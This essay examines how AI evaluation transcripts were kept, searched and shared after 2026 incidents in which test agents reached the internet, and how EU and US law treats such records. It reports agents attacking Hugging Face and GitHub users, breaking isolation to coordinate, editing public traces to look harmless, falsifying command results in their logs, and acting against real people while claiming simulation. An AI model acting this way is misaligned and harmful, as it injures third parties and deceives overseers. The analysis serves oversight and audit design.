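On July 25, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began a routine evaluation on its own research systems. It ran seven models a total of 122 times, with internet access and without the developers' usual filters against cyberattacks. On the morning of July 28, its security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and stopped all the runs within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

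AISI then reviewed all 122 runs with automated scans and had experts read the transcripts. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It could start at once because it already had the transcripts.

AISI had a complete set of transcripts, but it discovered the incident through general network monitoring, after the models had been acting outside the exercise for up to three days. It had no system for watching the evaluation as it ran, so the transcripts helped only afterwards.

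Before AISI published its report on August 4, it alerted GitHub, the code-sharing site the agents had used, and the two worked together to clean up and notify the users the model had contacted. OpenAI (2026) reports that it heard from AISI on August 3, six days after the discovery and one day before publication. AISI presumably needed some of that time to establish which model had done what, but OpenAI could have used an earlier warning to check other tests of the same model.

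AISI appears to have a complete record of this evaluation, although in August it was still auditing older evaluations for similar behaviour that nobody had noticed. The public traces were less reliable. When someone challenged one agent's contribution on GitHub, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless, so the public page could have misled anyone who relied on it.

Even a full set of transcripts couldn't settle what Mythos 5 had believed, because the model often reasoned that its targets were simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and put the model through it again. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it acknowledged, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers needed the model and the details of the original test, as well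 as the logs. AISI (2026) published these findings on October 23 and noted that Anthropic had independently done an alignment analysis.

### The transcripts Anthropic missed

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an internal test and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, in response, Anthropic began searching its own transcripts for incidents on July 23 and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

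The search covered 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs. All three took place in or through a test environment of Irregular's, an outside firm that builds cybersecurity tests and helps run them. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

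Anthropic notified Irregular and the three affected organisations on July 27 and published its findings on July 30. By then it had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The earliest of the three incidents dated from April. If Anthropic had deleted its transcripts after scoring them, the organisations might never have found out.

But Anthropic had kept this evidence for about three months without noticing what was in it. The company acknowledged that it and Irregular could both have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) adds that the company had monitored some high-risk evaluations, but had generally run automated reviews afterward on only a sample of transcripts.

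The July search was also incomplete. Anthropic had used an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts because there were so many to search and the company wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's staff came across these runs in August while assembling transcripts for METR's planned review of the incidents. They included a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

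Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. These included training runs, evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity and the logs of subordinate agents. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. That is reassuring, but Anthropic relied on one of its own models to assess how others had behaved.

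METR's review had therefore improved the record before METR reported anything. Anthropic apparently didn't know that its search had left out the transcripts, and nothing suggests that it hid them. Even an honest developer can mistakenly assure an evaluator that a file is complete, which is a problem for any evaluator that relies on that assurance.

Anthropic also changed its mind about transcripts it had already read. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, partly because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. After a longer analysis, Anthropic concluded that Claude had often disregarded evidence that it was not in a simulation, and that Anthropic should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's own statements. It released the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could build on the analysis. In July it had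 withheld the other transcripts to protect the affected organisations.

### What Irregular's records added

On July 29, two days after Anthropic's notice, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during tests that should have been isolated. The dates suggest that Anthropic's notice prompted Irregular to check its work for other clients.

OpenAI's account of this incident relies heavily on Irregular's investigation. Irregular worked out what the model had done to one real website and had found no effects beyond that site's data. It was still auditing its records when OpenAI published the account on August 4. It had also been in contact about related incidents involving other labs in the same environment.

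Anthropic's transcripts cover only its own models, so searching all of them would not have revealed any of this. Irregular had tested models from several companies, so it was in a much better position to see that they shared a problem. If evaluators had to return every transcript to the developer and keep no copy, nobody could easily notice a problem that several companies' models share.

However, Irregular was also investigating a fault in its own test environment, using its own records. It had an interest in the outcome, as AISI and Anthropic did when they investigated themselves. Other evaluators checked their records too. METR reported at the end of August that an initial scan of its evaluations had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties.

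These cases don't show that evaluators look after records better than developers do. AISI discovered its incident within days while Anthropic took months, but AISI was faster because of its network monitoring, not because it had the transcripts. All the cases involved cybersecurity tests with reduced safeguards, and the organisations were searching unusually hard after OpenAI's announcement. The comparison also leaves out incidents that nobody found or whose transcripts somebody had already deleted. Legal ownership of the transcripts played no visible part, since the organisations that found incidents did so because they had files and searched them.

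Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow certain practices. The practices cover isolation from the internet, checks before testing, clear limits in the instructions and live monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions. They don't include a period for keeping transcripts or a deadline for reporting incidents. OpenAI promised to review how it and its evaluators notify each other.

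### Six days at OpenAI

The Hugging Face incident was much larger. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which reports that it cut off their access on July 13.

On July 28, METR published a proposal for how outsiders could investigate such incidents, including the access they might need and how they should share their findings. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to search a model's training data for signs of how often similar incidents had occurred during training.

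The agreement METR reached with OpenAI the next day was narrower. It allowed two METR employees and a contractor from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research to answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, including one that OpenAI had added. OpenAI limited the investigation to June 26 to July 13, which excluded earlier incidents during training and the agents' later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The investigators also couldn't examine whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, how it had arisen in training, or how well OpenAI had handled its own inquiry.

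Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe in unusual detail how they obtained the record. They worked on OpenAI's premises for two days at the end of July, starting with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They asked for more and received about 200, along with 1.2 million entries from the agents' main message board. Most of the message-board data arrived late on the final day.

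The investigators could use the message board to test whether the transcripts were complete. If OpenAI had provided every relevant transcript, each message on the board should also appear in the transcript of the agent that wrote it. During a second visit, in early August, the investigators drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, but the investigators could match only three of those to an author in their transcripts. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and matched six. It then repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

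OpenAI invited the investigators back for two more days in mid-August and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board, a search similar to one the investigators had proposed. When the investigators repeated their test with all roughly 1,300 transcripts, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the relevant activity on the board.

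Auditors similarly check a company's books against a separate source, such as a bank's records. Here the separate source was the message board, which showed that the investigators had based their first two drafts on less than half of the evidence.

The missing transcripts mattered because the investigators did not learn until their third visit that agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the log showed made-up results for some commands. All the cases they found were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. They had also mistaken an agent's name, which appeared throughout the record, for a stage of a project.

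OpenAI attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators saw no sign that it had. But the falsified entries mean that a record can be false even when the developer hands over exactly what its systems recorded. Audit rules guard against alterations by the client or the auditor, while an AI evaluation also has to guard against alterations by the model.

### The investigators' own papers

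The investigators' record of their own work had gaps too. The transcripts were so long that GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis. It wrote well over a thousand pages, which three people could only spot-check. The same model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made errors that the investigators took some time to notice, and they couldn't rule out that it had deliberately misled them. They also couldn't query the internal research model that made up most of the other agents. OpenAI had deactivated it and said its own researchers couldn't use it either.

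The investigators mention that the searches on their first visit included "some other sweeps we no longer recall". They also couldn't repeat some of their early experiments on the full set of transcripts. An auditor who failed to document a procedure would have violated AS 1215. The comparison is harsh for six days' work on an enormous record, but it shows how little of the investigation another expert could repeat from the published report.

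OpenAI apparently kept the transcripts. The investigators analysed them on its premises and returned whenever they needed more data. Even their unfinished first draft stayed there overnight, until OpenAI sent it to their outside accounts on August 1 with some supporting material.

OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed part of the method for a second check on how much activity was missing from the transcripts, so readers have to take that check partly on trust. The report explains the main check in full.

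The two sides exchanged drafts until August 24. The investigators published their report on August 26, at the same time as OpenAI's report, which they had not seen in advance. They state at the top of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions.

### Was the investigation independent?

Some readers thought the report shouldn't be called independent. OpenAI had chosen the dates, supplied the data and edited the result. It had also provided about $400,000 in computing credits for the analysis, by the investigators' estimate. If it disliked their conclusions, it could end the arrangement or not invite them next time. Critics argued that this power could influence a report even if OpenAI never used it. Some wanted a law requiring companies to admit outside investigators after serious incidents.

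Wijk and colleagues concede part of this, writing that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They knew their report might discourage other developers from admitting outsiders, and this affected some of their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. But they stand by their substantive conclusions. They took no payment apart from the credits, and they thought OpenAI had been forthcoming.

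The timeline gives each side some support. On August 3, the investigators sent OpenAI a proposal for a fuller set of data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose to go ahead without it because assembling everything would have taken much longer. If OpenAI had stopped there, the public would have received a report based on roughly 30% of the activity. But it repeated the investigators' test on a larger sample, confirmed that the data were inadequate and supplied far more. A company trying to hide what happened would probably not have done that. Still, the decision was OpenAI's, and the investigators could not have forced it.

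Their admission about judgement calls is harder to assess. Readers can see whether the report criticises OpenAI, but not how it would have differed if its writers had not needed OpenAI's goodwill.

### METR's terms with Anthropic

METR's agreements with Anthropic changed during the autumn. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older arrangement and expected different terms in future. Two later METR publications followed a broader engagement: *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). The agreement to investigate Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents is separate.

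| Work for which METR had access | What METR could see | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Review of the misalignment section, published October 20 | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
| Assessment of AI research and development, published November 5 | A private version of the risk report and extensive other non-public data | Could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and whether important findings depended on it |
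| Investigation of the four incidents | Transcripts, including some from outside the period of the incidents, and employees free to share confidential information | Not covered in Anthropic's summary of the agreement |

Anthropic had the most power over the October 20 review, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Under the later terms, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, probably because METR had seen much more. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster.

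METR could still publish its main conclusions, including an unwelcome one. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what they are missing. But they can't judge the redacted evidence for themselves, which matters here because another expert might have read it differently. METR reported that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to weigh it.

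The investigation of the four incidents should give METR better evidence than it had at OpenAI. When Anthropic first discussed the investigation in July, the plan was to give METR access to all the transcripts and let it run the relevant models. As Anthropic describes it, the initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree. Anthropic could therefore refuse an extension, though it says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary. Anthropic also doesn't say in its summary whether METR can keep copies of what it reads.

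AISI wanted METR to review its incident as well, and in August the two were still working out the scope. AISI, itself an evaluator, has the record of that incident, so METR would depend on AISI for access much as it depended on OpenAI.

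## What do AI laws say about keeping and handing over test records?

METR could read the transcripts of the 2026 testing incidents only on terms it had negotiated with whoever held them. A law could have given METR or a regulator the right to see them. The main laws on frontier AI are the EU's AI Act, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. None of them specifies who owns an evaluation record or how long an outside evaluator must keep its own papers.

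The table also includes the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for AI developers and the EU's audit rules for large online platforms, which already apply to technology companies.

| Rules | What the company must keep | For how long | Who can demand it | The outsider's own papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Technical documentation, including test results | Ten years for the EU representative of a foreign developer | The European Commission and national authorities | Not covered |
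| EU Code of Practice | A detailed description of its evaluations and their results | At least ten years after release | The Commission's AI Office | Not covered |
| California | Information it redacted from published safety documents | Five years | No specific power | Not covered |
| New York, from 2027 | The same | Five years | No specific power | Not covered |
| Illinois, audits from 2028 | The same, plus the unredacted audit report | Five years, or for the audit report, the model's deployment plus five years | State officials can get the audit report, with redactions | Exempt from freedom-of-information requests if the state obtains them |
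| EU platform audits | Documents supporting its risk assessments | At least three years | The Commission and the national regulator | The Commission can demand information from the auditor |

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

Under the AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model must document how it tested the model and what it found. Developers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also describe their evaluation criteria, metrics and methods, and any internal or external adversarial testing.

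These duties require developers to describe their tests but not to keep the test records. In the 200-run example, a developer could probably comply by carefully describing the tasks, the scoring method and the corrected 30% score, without keeping any transcripts.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring transcripts. Signing is voluntary, but signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, can use it to show that they comply with the Act. For each model with systemic risk, they send the AI Office a report with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from every relevant evaluation. They must also include any run that matters to understanding the risk, and provide more samples if the office asks.

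Five transcripts drawn at random from the 200 would include at least one of the 30 disputed runs about 56% of the time. The AI Office would therefore have a fair chance of noticing the problem, but it couldn't tell from five transcripts how common it was. It would have to ask for more, and the developer could supply them only if someone had kept them. If the evaluator had worked under zero data retention, it would have the only copies, and the Code doesn't bind evaluators.

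Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test these models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for suitable evaluators and found none. As far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, the developer includes the evaluators' reports in its own report to the AI Office, in a way that lets the evaluators keep control over publishing their findings. A contract that gives the developer a right of written approval, like the ones OpenAI has excerpted, could therefore still keep a report from the public.

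Evaluators have more protection when they study a model that is already on the market. A signatory may not train its models on the evaluator's test data without permission, and it may not retaliate against an evaluator that publishes its findings and follows certain rules of conduct. Its disclosure policy can't delay publication by more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk. If this limit also applied to tests before release, it would replace OpenAI's veto with a delay of about six weeks.

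The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. It can require a developer to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that isn't enough, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can demand access through the developer's interface or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

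A test by the Commission would produce a record that the developer hadn't selected. The Act doesn't specify who keeps the transcripts, and leaves the detailed arrangements for such tests to implementing rules.

The Commission's power to demand documents under the EU AI Act covers the developer and its EU representative, but not the evaluators that the developer hires. If METR had the only copy of a transcript, the Commission could ask for it, but would need a different legal power to compel METR to hand it over.

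### How the EU treats platform auditors

The EU gave the Commission more power over auditors when it regulated online platforms. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets the detailed rules. The auditor gets access to the company's data, staff, premises and algorithms. The auditor's report must describe the tests it performed, the evidence it relied on, where that evidence came from and when the auditor collected it.

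A platform may remove confidential information from the version it publishes, but it must send the complete report to the Commission and its national regulator. The regulators can then check whether the platform removed anything important, which readers of a redacted METR report can't do.

The regulation mostly covers gathering evidence and reporting on it, and leaves ownership of the auditor's file to the contract. Large accounting firms do many of these audits, so they probably keep their working papers, as their profession normally does.

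Ownership matters less under the Digital Services Act because the Commission can demand information directly from the auditor. When it investigates a platform, it can demand information from anyone in business who is likely to have it, and the Act explicitly includes the platform's auditors. An auditor that ignores a formal demand or gives misleading answers can be fined up to 1% of its annual turnover. Auditors owe the platform confidentiality, but under the Act this duty must not hinder supervision and enforcement. The Commission can also order a platform to retain documents.

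The AI Act has no equivalent for evaluators. One reason may be that the Digital Services Act requires the audit, whereas the AI Act gives developers more choice about whether to use outside evaluators. But that choice doesn't make an evaluator's transcripts any less useful to the Commission.

### What New York removed

California's law, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, regardless of their capability. A developer of such models with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how much third-party evaluators were involved.

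New York's law requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Both laws let a developer redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security if it keeps the unredacted information for five years.

This duty covers only what a developer redacts from a document it publishes. If the developer in the 200-run example publishes a sentence stating that an outside evaluator tested the model and scored it at 30%, it has redacted nothing, so the duty doesn't require it to keep anything. If it blacks out the score, it must keep the number for five years, but not the transcripts behind it, because they were never part of the published document.

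New York originally planned to require more. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have made a large developer record the specific tests and results it used in its safety assessments, in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure. The developer would have had to keep that record for as long as it deployed the model, plus five years. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* recounts that the governor signed this version on December 19, 2025, only after negotiating changes to it with lawmakers, and signed the replacement on March 27, 2026.

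The replacement, published by the New York State Senate (2026), repeals the entire earlier article, including the duty to keep replicable details, and contains no similar duty. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*, the final law also lacks the third-party audits and whistleblower protections that appeared in earlier drafts.

The dropped requirement would have helped, though less than its wording suggests. A third party could have used those details to run the test again, but the original law didn't clearly require the developer to keep the transcripts of the first test, such as those of the 30 disputed runs.

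The rule could also have caused trouble for evaluators, because it required the developer to keep the details of a test even if an outside evaluator had run it. To replicate a test on 40 private tasks, a third party would need the tasks and probably the answer keys, which evaluators have good reasons to withhold from developers. A better rule might have let the evaluator keep that part of the record.

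Under the original version, the attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation of any of the developer's duties, including the duty to keep test details. The final version also caps penalties at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and applies them to a list of specific failures. That list includes failing to publish a required document but not failing to retain one.

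New York could still ask for more, because the RAISE Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements, including for information after a serious incident. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). It is unclear whether the office or the unit will pay much attention to test records, since the law barely mentions them.

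### The Illinois auditor's notes

Illinois will have the first of these state laws to require an outside audit. Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois Governor signed Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the signing date as July 6, 2026. From January 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent third party every year to check whether it has complied with the Act's safety requirements, including that it follow its own safety framework. The auditor doesn't have to test a model. It might read an evaluator's report on the 200 runs and check whether the developer responded to the score as it had promised.

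The auditor is entitled to all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. But to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, national security or public safety, the developer can restrict the auditor's "note taking, copying, retaining, or removing materials". The developer can also require the auditor to read everything on the developer's premises. The Act has no procedure for an auditor who thinks these restrictions go too far.

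An auditor could therefore sign a report and keep almost no evidence to support it. If someone challenged the report two years later, the auditor would have to rely on memory or ask the developer to see the evidence again. The PCAOB would regard a public-company audit with so little documentation as deficient.

The Act requires audits to be consistent with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". American accountants use the first part of that phrase to mean the AICPA's standards on financial audits, which require auditors to document their work and keep the file for at least five years. A court could decide that the Illinois auditor has the same duties. But the Act doesn't define the phrase, and it would be strange to require a full set of working papers while letting the developer forbid note-taking. The state could settle the question by specifying which standards it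 means.

The developer has the clearer duty. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that the developer must keep an unredacted copy of the audit report for as long as it deploys the model and for five years afterward. Within 30 days of receiving the report, it must also publish a redacted copy and send it to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. If these officials ask for the report, they also get a redacted version, whereas the EU's platform regulators receive the full text.

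The report has to describe the audit's methods and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed, but it doesn't have to include the information itself. The Illinois General Assembly apparently expected the state might sometimes obtain more, because the Act exempts an auditor's "work papers" from freedom-of-information requests if the state comes to possess them. No provision requires anyone to hand them over, and the Act doesn't specify who owns them. As in New York, the listed penalties don't cover retention failures.

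Incident reports won't fill the gap, because none of the three states requires a developer to attach the transcript. A developer that reports a critical safety incident must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it.

### When a regulator demands the record

A regulator can obtain a transcript without an AI law. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer-protection law. It asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

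The FTC is using its general power to investigate unfair or deceptive business practices. Test records can be important evidence in such an investigation. For example, if a developer told customers that outside tests had shown its model to be safe, the test transcripts might show whether that was true.

In these investigations, the FTC can send a civil investigative demand to anyone it has reason to believe has relevant material in their "possession, custody, or control", so it doesn't have to find the owner. The recipient can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw the demand. If the recipient still refuses to comply, the FTC has to ask a federal court to enforce it. Courts usually do so if the investigation is within the agency's authority, the request is reasonably specific and the material is relevant.

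So the FTC could serve a demand on an evaluator as well as a developer. The demands reported in October went to AI companies and people who work for them, but an evaluator that kept its own transcripts would be an obvious next source of evidence, especially if the developer had used zero data retention. METR's non-profit status probably wouldn't excuse it from complying, because an organisation can be a witness even if the FTC couldn't sue it for its own conduct. The FTC would find it harder to get records from a government evaluator such as the UK institute, which is part of a foreign state.

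An evaluator can resist a demand that is meant to punish it. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a non-profit that monitors the press, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An evaluator whose findings angered the government might make the same argument.

A confidentiality agreement would not be a defence against a legal demand for test records, because a contract between two parties can't cancel a public authority's powers. Amerada Hess, for example, couldn't protect its auditor's papers from the tax authority by telling the auditor, Arthur Young, not to comply. OpenAI's published terms already allow disclosures that the law requires. The FTC must still protect trade secrets in records it obtains through such a demand, and the public can't get those records through freedom-of-information requests.

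Private lawsuits work in much the same way, because a party can subpoena documents from someone who isn't involved in the case. An evaluator has somewhat more protection here, since a US judge can cancel or limit a subpoena that would reveal trade secrets, or that seeks an outside expert's own research when neither side asked for that research. The second exception might protect an evaluator that tested a public model on its own initiative, but probably not one that the developer hired.

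Legal privilege protects records from disclosure better than confidentiality does, and a developer might try to obtain it by having its lawyers commission the evaluation, but this doesn't always work. After customer data was stolen from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over Mandiant's report in 2020 because the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit. A claim of privilege over a routine evaluation before a model's release would be weak for the same reason.

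Ownership can still affect who must produce a record. Under US law, a company may "control" documents that someone else holds if it has a legal right to get them. If a contract makes the evaluator's transcripts OpenAI's property, the FTC could argue that OpenAI has to retrieve them. The FTC would have to serve the evaluator instead if the evaluator owns them and OpenAI has no right to copies.

The contract matters much more when a regulator asks for a record without compelling anyone to produce it, because an evaluator that volunteered its transcripts could breach its agreement. California and Illinois stop developers from using contracts to silence employees who report serious dangers, but these protections cover employees responsible for handling safety incidents and don't clearly extend to an outside evaluator's staff. An evaluator that wants to cooperate may therefore prefer to be subpoenaed.

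The European Commission's inquiries also raise the question of whether the AI Act covers the tests at all. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption applies to such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as early as that month.

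The exemption covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. It could therefore protect the records of the internal research model that made up most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. It would be less help with GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that was also involved. The Commission could also reply that the Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess the risks from developing those models, as well as from releasing them. Whether the exemption applies will affect evaluators too, because much of their most important work takes place before release.

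Even a valid demand can't recover a deleted transcript. A developer that expects an investigation generally has to preserve the relevant evidence, and it is a crime for anyone to destroy records to obstruct a federal investigation. But an evaluator that routinely deletes its transcripts when a contract ends, with no investigation underway or expected, probably wouldn't break any of the AI laws described here.

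## Which audit rule fits an AI evaluator?

The external auditor's rule fits better when an evaluator publishes a conclusion under its own name. But the accountants' reasons for that rule support letting the evaluator keep a complete copy of its record much more clearly than they support making the evaluator the owner. Developers also have better reasons than audit clients to want control of the record, and some of the usual replies to those reasons fail.

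### The accountants' reasons and the 200 runs

An evaluator that lowers a score from 45% to 30% needs the transcripts of the 30 disputed runs to support its opinion, just as an auditor needs its notes on the invoices. The evaluator needs them more, because a second auditor who examines the same invoices should find the same errors, whereas a model's answers vary from run to run. The Frontier Model Forum regards some variation as unavoidable when outsiders try to replicate a test. If each run had a 30% chance of success, a fresh set of 200 would score between about 24% and 36% in 95% of cases. That would be good evidence that 45% was too high, but it wouldn't show whether the evaluator judged the 30 disputed runs fairly.

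Old answers also matter when the test turns out to be faulty. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems in its FrontierMath benchmark and removed another 12, together 42% of the total, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. To find out how an earlier model's score would change, someone has to regrade its old answers, if anyone kept them, or run the model again, if it still exists.

Independence is harder to carry over to AI evaluation. An accountant's independence depends partly on the client being unable to predict the tests. An evaluator that works through the developer's servers begins to lose that unpredictability with its first prompt, because the developer can read each task as it arrives, whoever owns it. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the tests. Ownership alone would not limit the developer's access in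 this way.

Owning the record can protect an evaluator from later orders about it, such as a demand to delete the 30 transcripts. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) warns that too much developer control over an evaluator's notes or records could undermine an assessment's independence, or at least its credibility. But ownership doesn't change the evaluator's wish to be invited to test the next model. A US public company can change its auditor but must have one, whereas a developer can often stop inviting evaluators altogether.

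The self-defence argument is stronger for evaluators than for accountants. Evaluators usually have far less money than the companies they test, and Brundage and colleagues fear that a developer might sue over an honest finding that hurt its products or share price. Suppose the evaluator publishes the 45% score, the developer delays its release for two months, and someone then discovers that the scoring program accepted empty files. The lost sales could be many times the evaluator's fee. The evaluator's best defence would be a dated record of the checks it made before publishing, although the record would hurt it if it showed no checks. If the developer had the only copy, it would control the evidence for both sides until a court intervened.

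Of the reasons for letting auditors own their working papers, outsiders' reliance on the audit best distinguishes an auditor from an ordinary consultant. A customer or insurer who reads that the model scored 30% can't check the figure, so it would be unwise to leave the only evidence with the developer, which benefits from the figure. In accountancy, though, public reliance also justifies letting tax authorities and inspectors read the papers. AI evaluators have no equivalent of the PCAOB's inspectors. If an evaluator claimed to own its records as an accountant does but didn't accept inspection, it would be asking the public to trust it instead of the developer, and the public would be no better able to check the results.

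### When a test leaks into training

A company gains little from seeing last year's audit sample if the auditor chooses different invoices this year. But AI evaluators often reuse their tasks, because good tasks take a long time to write and scores are easiest to compare when every model is tested on the same ones. A developer that sees the tasks once could therefore spoil them for years.

Contamination occurs when a model's training data include a test's tasks, their answers or close variants, so the model can succeed by remembering. A developer could cause this deliberately, or an engineer could cause it accidentally by collecting prompts from the company's servers as training data without realising that some came from an evaluator. A team might also notice which tasks the model fails and write practice problems like them. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry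 ministry (ISED), warns that developers can use released tasks to generate new training data. It concludes that evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce the risk substantially.

A developer can distort the result even without training on the tasks. If it runs them on ten versions of a model and releases the one with the most favourable score, some of that version's advantage will be due to luck.

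Public tests show how readily models absorb material they encounter. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base one problem from HumanEval, a well-known set of programming problems. The model solved it and then wrote out the next problems in the test, in order. This is a base model, meaning it has had only the first stage of training. The researchers counted a problem as leaked from a base model only if the model reproduced the complete question and the reference answer, so they would have missed models that remembered a problem only roughly.

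OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports a similar problem with a test of software repairs. Every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Models that had seen a problem in training were also more likely to solve it. But the problems came from public software projects, and HumanEval is public too, so neither case shows that developers have trained on private tasks taken from an evaluator's prompts.

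In a test of dangerous abilities, memorised answers can work against the developer, because a higher score may oblige it to add safeguards. But training can also lower a score. Suppose the developer's next model can solve 20 of the 40 private tasks every time, scoring 50%. If it has learned to refuse five of those 20, it scores 37.5%, below the 40% threshold, even though it is just as capable on tasks it hasn't seen. A developer could cause this unintentionally by training the model to refuse dangerous-looking prompts from its servers.

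Evaluators have some ways to detect contamination. SecureBio's tests include "canary" strings, distinctive pieces of text that should appear nowhere else. A model that can recite one has probably trained on the test. SecureBio also compares results on shared and private tasks, and a large gap in either direction can reveal a leak. However, once an evaluator runs private tasks through the developer's servers, they are no longer entirely private unless the developer discards the prompts.

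Brundage and colleagues therefore propose that companies commit not to view, retain or train on test inputs and outputs without the auditor's explicit consent. This commitment would protect the evaluator better than ownership would, because the developer's servers could keep five copies of each of the evaluator's 40 tasks even if the evaluator owned them.

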